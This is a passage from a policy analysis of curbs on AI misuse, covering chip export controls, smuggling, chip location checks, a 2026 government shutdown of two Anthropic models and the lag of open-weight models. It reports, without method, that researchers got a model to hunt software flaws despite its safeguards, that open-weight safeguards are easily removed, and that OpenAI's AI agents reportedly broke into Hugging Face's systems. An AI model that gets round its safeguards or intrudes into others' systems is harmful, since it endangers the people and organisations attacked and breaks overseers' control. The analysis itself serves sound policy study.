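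Inference is also getting cheaper. According to Puri, the price of GPT-4's output was \$120 per million tokens in early 2023, and the comparable GPT-4.1 later cost about a fifteenth as much. The hardware is improving faster than its raw speed suggests. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a new Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the combined capacity of all AI chips sold to date for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. One Nvidia GB300 chip can do as much of this work as eight of the older H200s.

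A limit that counts only operations per second would therefore allow more inference with each new generation of chips. The memory cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty would offset some of this, but not the gains from moving data faster. The index is a calculation, and the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output in a test with the model Kimi K3. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, with Nvidia's next generation bringing a gain of about 2.2 times instead of eight.

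None of these figures establishes how much inference a dangerous task needs. To find out, researchers could give one open-weight model a set of harmless tasks as hard as the dangerous ones and vary only the computing budget, from a single desktop computer to thousands of chips. Limits on clusters larger than 16 H100s would deprive an attacker of something useful if the success rate kept rising well beyond that size, but would do nothing to stop people from using that model if the rate stopped rising sooner. For biology, the test would have to include novices doing the laboratory work, because a better plan on paper may not lead to a better result. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with new models every year or so, to see how quickly small clusters reach success rates that once required large ones.

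## Whether AI chips can be kept from determined buyers

The United States has made the most determined attempt to keep AI chips from particular buyers. Its export controls mainly target China, but Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips by buying them through other countries or renting them abroad.

### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022 and strengthened them a year later. BIS says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for the companies that fabricate and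 package chips.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

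President Trump loosened the policy towards China as well. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100. BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales, but since January 2026 it has considered them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, and they can't use production capacity that US customers need. Buyers must follow screening procedures, a third party in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the country.

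The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia then reported \$2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending in October. If each chip cost roughly \$30,000, about the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be around 80,000 chips.

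On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who said that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped. The low numbers are therefore poor evidence that American controls work, since Washington was willing to allow sales for most of 2026.

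### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The rules did apply if a Chinese company bought the chips itself or used more than half of a data centre's capacity.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

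The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit is equivalent to:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

Data centres that share work across a network count as one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer who trains or supplies models for a restricted company, so operators may have to ask about their customers' customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to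 obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licences, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not, and BIS issued the rule anyway. Nvidia says it will comply and now supports legislation to authorise the restrictions. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia \$44–62 billion in data-centre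 revenue next year, although Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training, since 750 H100s running at 30% of their maximum speed would need about 70 years to match the largest known training run. But at that speed they could perform $10^{24}$ operations in 52 days and train the large open-weight model from the earlier worked example in about ten months. A state that wanted only a specialised biological model could probably train it while renting too little computing power for the rule to apply.

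### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers have to extrapolate from cases that came to light. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range makes it hard to tell whether enforcement is improving.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026. It traced purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia, and examined the ownership of a company that had imported \$4.6 billion of chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a larger alleged scheme, in which the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

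US prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least \$160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

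Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already has. CNAS's estimates suggest that smuggling is substantial, since even the middle of its range, 140,000 chips, would fill several large data centres. But Nvidia is right to compare smuggling with China's total supply, because if China can make or lawfully rent far more chips than it smuggles, stopping the smuggling will slow its AI companies only a little.

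### Finding chips after they leave the factory

The proposed remedies mostly try to establish where a chip is. A location check relies on signal delay, as Hendrycks and colleagues' firmware would. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes $t$ seconds to arrive, the chip's distance $d$ from the server can't exceed:

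$$d \leq \frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times t}{2}$$

A server can check a chip's location by timing the chip's reply. If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a server there gets its reply in four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A reply from Beijing, about 4,300 km away, would take at least 29 milliseconds. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the method can therefore rule out greater distances. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because network congestion also causes delays. At best, the method is accurate to about 20 miles, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

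Checks that use the security functions of existing chips are now much closer to wide use, despite their low readiness rating in *Technical Requirements*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a sixth of the number held in Hong Kong alone. Nvidia has announced neither a start date for the requirement nor penalties for ignoring it.

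Location checks don't work until a chip is installed, because a chip in a crate can't respond to a signal. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to fake. CSET also concludes that the best system would combine location checks with a few physical inspections.

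Inspectors need to arrive with little or no notice so that the owner can't prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the complaint seems fair, especially because the bill would let the Commerce Department choose audits instead of location checks.

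No general registry of chips exists yet. The monthly reports on sales in the five South-East Asian and South American countries are a small step towards one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

| Remedy | Progress by early December 2026 | What it can detect | Main difficulty |
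|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Monthly reports on some sales in five countries | Chips that don't match the records | Keeping records current after resale |
| Location checks | Nvidia will require them of some customers; a bill in Congress would go further | An installed chip that is far from where it should be | No view of chips in transit |
| Limits on remote access | In force, on uncertain legal authority | Large rentals to companies based in restricted countries | Learning who ultimately uses the computing power |
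| Inspections | Nvidia plans checks after delivery; the same bill could require audits | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Staff time, and staging by the owner |

### What Congress may require

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December three bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, which the March version gave it up to a year to do. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would limit remote access. The Match Act would push allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three. Congress had not yet passed the package,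 though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would cost the government little. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of \$12 million through 2031. Such a small increase in staff is also a reason to doubt that BIS would check the results thoroughly. If each location alert took one employee a day to investigate, ten people could handle only about 2,500 a year.

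The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's own tracking requirement, announced a few weeks later, makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible.

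A stronger objection is that controls drive customers to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after which foreign companies began selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Beijing's refusal of the H200 weakens his argument, because China is promoting its own chips even when American ones are available. But BIS couldn't control chips made without American technology, and Nvidia's location checks wouldn't work on them.

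### A dozen chips or a hundred thousand

All these measures aim to deny large numbers of chips to companies and states. If a state wants 100,000 chips and the controls stop 95% of them, it gets 5,000, and a training run that would have taken three months takes five years. The controls have succeeded in that case, but the large open-weight model in the worked example runs on 14 H100s, so those 5,000 chips would be enough for about 350 projects that only need to run such a model.

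Smuggling on a large scale is also much easier to discover. If each shipment has an independent chance $q$ of attracting attention, the chance that the authorities notice at least one of $n$ shipments is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$, the chance that a shipment is exposed, is 2%, a network that makes 200 shipments has about a 98% chance of being exposed at least once, and may then lose its suppliers and staff. A group that needs only one shipment has a 2% chance of exposure.

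Most small groups wouldn't need to smuggle chips. American export controls don't restrict buyers inside the United States, and buyers in much of Europe can import advanced chips without a licence. A group could also rent chips. The new rule on remote access applies only to computing power for companies based in restricted countries, so it doesn't cover a terrorist cell that rents through a company registered in an unrestricted country. Fourteen H100s are also less than 2% of the rule's limit.

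### Whether tracking could still reveal a small project

People who favour tracking could reply that it creates records about every chip, including those in small clusters. If 14 chips disappeared from a data centre, their owner would have to explain why they had stopped responding. Cloud providers would know more about their customers, and an investigator with a suspect's name could ask them what that person had rented.

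There is some evidence that the authorities can notice small shipments, but it comes from an investigation of a group that had already made larger ones. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports to China of 400 A100s, an older chip, and said that law enforcement had stopped later shipments that included 50 H200s. Fifty chips is close to what a misuse project might want, but the case doesn't show that investigators would have noticed a shipment of that size on its own.

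False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a tracking system covers a million chips, and 0.5% of them stop responding each month because of faults, repairs or network trouble. Fourteen stolen chips would then account for fewer than one in 300 of the roughly 5,000 monthly alerts. They would stand out more if they were neighbouring chips that vanished on the same day, and owners could be asked to prove that they had scrapped broken chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

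None of this helps if the project uses its own chips where it said they would be. Supporters of the Chip Security Act emphasise that location software can't detect what a chip is doing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, reasonably cites this to reassure companies that worry about surveillance, but it also means the software can't distinguish a chip used to design a weapon from one used to translate novels. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it operates. This would let the authorities disable a chip they knew was stolen, but to stop a lawful owner from carrying out an attack, they would still have to find out that the owner was planning one.

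Cloud providers are better placed because they already know how much each customer uses, but a rental of 14 chips for 20 hours looks the same as thousands of ordinary jobs. Checking customers' identities would catch someone already on a watch list and might deter others who didn't want to give their names. Reporting speed also matters, because a monthly report would arrive long after such a job had finished.

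Governments could test whether these checks reveal small projects, much as the US policy on synthetic DNA provides for trial orders to suppliers. Testers could buy or rent between 10 and 50 chips under a range of false but plausible identities, and run harmless work that resembles a misuse project in size and duration. The results would need to show how many testers and how many ordinary customers of the same size were flagged, and whether anyone investigated before the work finished. If the checks flagged 60% of testers and 1% of ordinary customers, and an investigation followed within hours, they would provide useful early warning. If they flagged both groups at about the same rate, the records would be useful only to investigators who already had a suspect. A real case in which a chip record or cloud check alerted investigators to a small malicious project before an informant or a suspicious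 purchase did would be better evidence still.

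## Whether capable models can be kept from determined users

A group that needs only a dozen chips will probably get them, so a lot depends on whether it can also get a capable model. A closed model is in one way easier to withhold than a chip, because it stays on its developer's computers and the developer can switch it off. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two strongest models, which were unavailable for 18 days. Nobody can switch off a model once its weights are published, and the day after the order a Chinese company published the weights of a model only a few months behind the leaders.

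### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its weaker models running.

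Lutnick gave no details of the danger. The reported reason was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 look for software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told officials about this, including the Treasury Secretary, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks described the technique as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

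Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. The company described the technique as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no frontier developer could release anything new. Anthropic did support giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

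Anthropic later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail Anthropic left out of its first statement. But every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the report it was checking had embarrassed it. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated, and Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The order probably denied attackers very little that they couldn't get from another model.

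Four House members, two from each party, raised this problem in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick. They asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard.

In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, the order is weak evidence of how a government would treat a company it had no dispute with.

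### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

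Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also applied to Britons and Canadians.

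It is even less clear that using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the easiest thing to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only its foreign staff. The government could instead treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology, such as those that help someone attack a network, but this would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. Treating access itself as an export would contradict the department's advice of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

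The department might reply that giving a user access to a model amounts to handing it over, because the user can copy it by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. Under existing rules, a company can give a finished program to a foreign national in the United States without "exporting" its source code, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct that code from the program.

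Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers under the Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion dropped its claims once the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). A future order would face the same objections because no court settled whether this one was lawful.

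The government had backed down in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique and had promised to look for security risks, help develop release standards and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement but, as Spencer Fane points out, gave no criteria for doing so.

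### Speed, precision and cost

Anthropic turned the models off within hours of the order, whereas the November rule on rented chips gives some data centres three months to obtain a licence. The order could take effect so quickly because one company held the weights and obeyed.

The shutdown was also about as imprecise as a restriction can be. A complete shutdown stops all legitimate use along with all misuse, so its targetedness ratio on Anderljung and Hazell's formula is 1, compared with 40 for the filter in the earlier example. If one use in 10,000 is a misuse, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the average misuse does more than 10,000 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. This assumes that the shutdown affects attackers and ordinary customers equally. If attackers could easily get what they wanted from another model, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the shutdown would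 be even harder to justify.

Nationality would have been a poor filter even if Anthropic had been able to check it, because it would have blocked a Canadian who defends a power grid but not an American who wants to attack one. Rozenshtein adds that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build these models into their own tools, so Anthropic would have to know about its customers' users as well as its own.

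The list of 26 June was far more precise because it named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 instead of trying to exclude everyone who couldn't, but it took two weeks. The government got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Nobody relied on GPT-5.6 yet, so holding it back probably disrupted customers much less than withdrawing Fable 5 did.

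The order harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, expect a lasting loss of trust to push foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models. Their main example is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 13 June and advertised as free of borders.

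The advertising may well have been a response to the order, but models take time to train, so Z.ai would presumably have released this one anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser also note that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in claiming that the order locked out most engineers at American laboratories, since their figures are for foreign-born staff and the order exempted citizens and permanent residents. The loss of trust is plausible, but 18 days is too short to measure it.

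### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker who can't use the best closed model may be able to wait for an open-weight one to match it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of how long that takes. In May 2026 its general estimate was that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

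The lag varies between models, and the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on this measure. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

Tuning for well-known tests can also make the gap look smaller. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months, though Epoch's index already includes some private tests. Private tests may also overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service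 can make a model look worse than it is.

Hacking ability is more relevant to misuse than a general average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with narrow tasks and with "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to carry out a longer attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the ranges. AISI put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

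AISI's estimate depends on the closed models it used for comparison, both released before April 2026. That month, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. Open-weight models might take longer to match these two models than they took to match Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier, so it had reached the April level at best.

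| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

(The July estimate is AISI's and the others are Epoch AI's.)

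These figures measure different things, so they don't establish a trend, but they make it unlikely that the lag is currently as long as two years, or so short that restricting closed models achieves nothing. An open model can be dangerous even while it lags behind closed ones. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly \$1,000 per exploit.

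### Copying a model through its answers

Some open-weight developers may catch up partly through distillation, which means sending a closed model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford spent less than \$600 to train a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and the result followed instructions much as OpenAI's did. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues) found that models trained this way mostly picked up the original's style and gained little of its knowledge or ability.

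Newer results are more worrying for anyone who wants to protect a model. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on examples generated by its own R1 model, including R1's written reasoning, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. But DeepSeek had full access to R1, whereas the developer of a closed model can hide or summarise its reasoning.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a developer has to notice that the accounts are connected. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports stricter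 chip controls on China, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Its count doesn't establish how much the copying improved the rivals' models.

Screening limits what a rival can copy, because a model that refuses questions about weapons gives the rival no answers to train on. But a rival can still copy general skills, such as planning and debugging, and combine them with knowledge from elsewhere. Copying is therefore probably more useful for building a model that can hack than for building one that knows a lot about pathogens.

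### Leaks and stolen weights

If somebody stole a model's weights and published them, the lag for that model would end at once. The best-known leaks began with people who had legitimate copies. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of its older models. These leaks are a good argument against giving weights to trusted partners. If 50 organisations had copies and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64%. Anthropic avoids this problem by giving vetted users access through its service.

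People have also stolen other secrets from AI companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about its technology, but reportedly didn't reach the systems where it kept its models.

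There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state or criminal group stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a developer might not notice a theft and a state would want to keep it secret. RAND also doubts that developers can stop the leading cyber powers. A state would have little reason to share stolen weights with a terrorist group, so theft by a state is quite a different risk from a leaker publishing the weights.

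### Safeguards that stay with the weights

Research generally finds that determined users can remove the safeguards on downloadable models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also reports that these safeguards are easy to bypass.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data seems to hold up better, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject but about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also withstood more than ten times as much further training on that subject as models with earlier kinds of safeguards.

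That is a promising result for small models. But the tests mainly measured what the models knew, not how well they could help someone in a laboratory, and the filtered models could still use hazardous information when a user supplied it. It is also hard to see how the method would prevent cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing good software.

### Whether a few months are enough

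A lag of four to seven months is long enough for quick software repairs but not for slower defences. None of the lag estimates covers biology, but if AISI's estimate applied to the biological abilities that Anthropic reported in Fable 5, open-weight models would match them between October 2026 and January 2027. Even if the lag were 14 months, twice AISI's upper figure, open-weight models would match them by August 2027, two months before the US policy on DNA screening takes full effect.

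Attackers get a capability when somebody publishes a comparable model or when somebody leaks the original, whichever happens first. If $T_{\text{publish}}$ and $T_{\text{leak}}$ are the number of months until each, the lag is:

$$L = \min(T_{\text{publish}}, T_{\text{leak}})$$

Suppose another developer will publish an equally capable model after six months, and there is a 10% chance that the original leaks after one month and otherwise doesn't leak. The average lag is 5.5 months. Perfect security would raise it only to six, while delaying the other developer's publication by another six months would raise it to 10.9. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. While other companies keep publishing strong models, better security can't extend the lag beyond the time those companies take to catch up. It mainly prevents a leak that would leave defenders one month instead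 of six, which still matters a lot if the model could help with a biological weapon.

Rules about publishing weights could gain more time, but American rules alone probably wouldn't. GLM-5.2 and its successor come from Z.ai and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot, both Chinese companies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored only 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6. If the US had banned its own companies from releasing strong open-weight models in the spring of 2026, an attacker could have downloaded a Chinese one. The government hasn't gone nearly that far. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight ones yet.

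People also disagree about whether such releases do more harm than good. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence developed against one attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated and that companies shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case is evidence for Delangue's side, but a technology company with skilled engineers is much better able to use an open model than most of the organisations that need defending.

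An agreement with China would affect the companies whose models attackers would otherwise download. China already has part of the regulatory system this would require. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that public-facing AI services must pass a security assessment and register with the Chinese authorities before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The Chinese government, which has its own reasons to worry about terrorists using such models, could add tests for help with weapons and make developers delay publishing any model that did too well on them.

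China would also give up more than the United States. The best American models are already closed, while Chinese companies use free weights to win customers abroad, especially those who fear that Washington might cut them off. The June order made that fear more reasonable. An agreement would be easier to reach if it covered only a few clearly dangerous abilities and required a delay of only a year or so, and if the United States promised not to withdraw ordinary access to its own models without warning.

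Public releases that broke such an agreement would be easy to detect. Anyone can see that a company has posted a model for download and test whether it has the forbidden ability, whereas inspectors can struggle to find a secret training run. An anonymous leak would be harder to attribute, and a government could encourage one and deny doing so. Developers in countries outside the agreement could also keep publishing models, so the extra time would last only until the best of them caught up.

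## Whether AI now replaces skilled people

A group with a dozen chips and a downloaded model may still fail because nobody in it has the necessary skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) points out that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the deep expertise it takes. This lack of skill is a barrier that no government has to enforce. If models can now supply the skill, preventing misuse will depend on restricting the remaining inputs.

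That would affect all five views. Controls on materials would become the main obstacle to a biological weapon, so any gap in DNA screening would be more dangerous. Withholding models would also matter more, because the model would supply the skill. Limits on compute would gain the least importance, since a model that gives advice runs on few chips. Governments still couldn't restrict skilled people, but attackers wouldn't need to recruit them. Anyone hoping to use a delay to build defences would have less time than they thought.

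### Knowing, doing and organising

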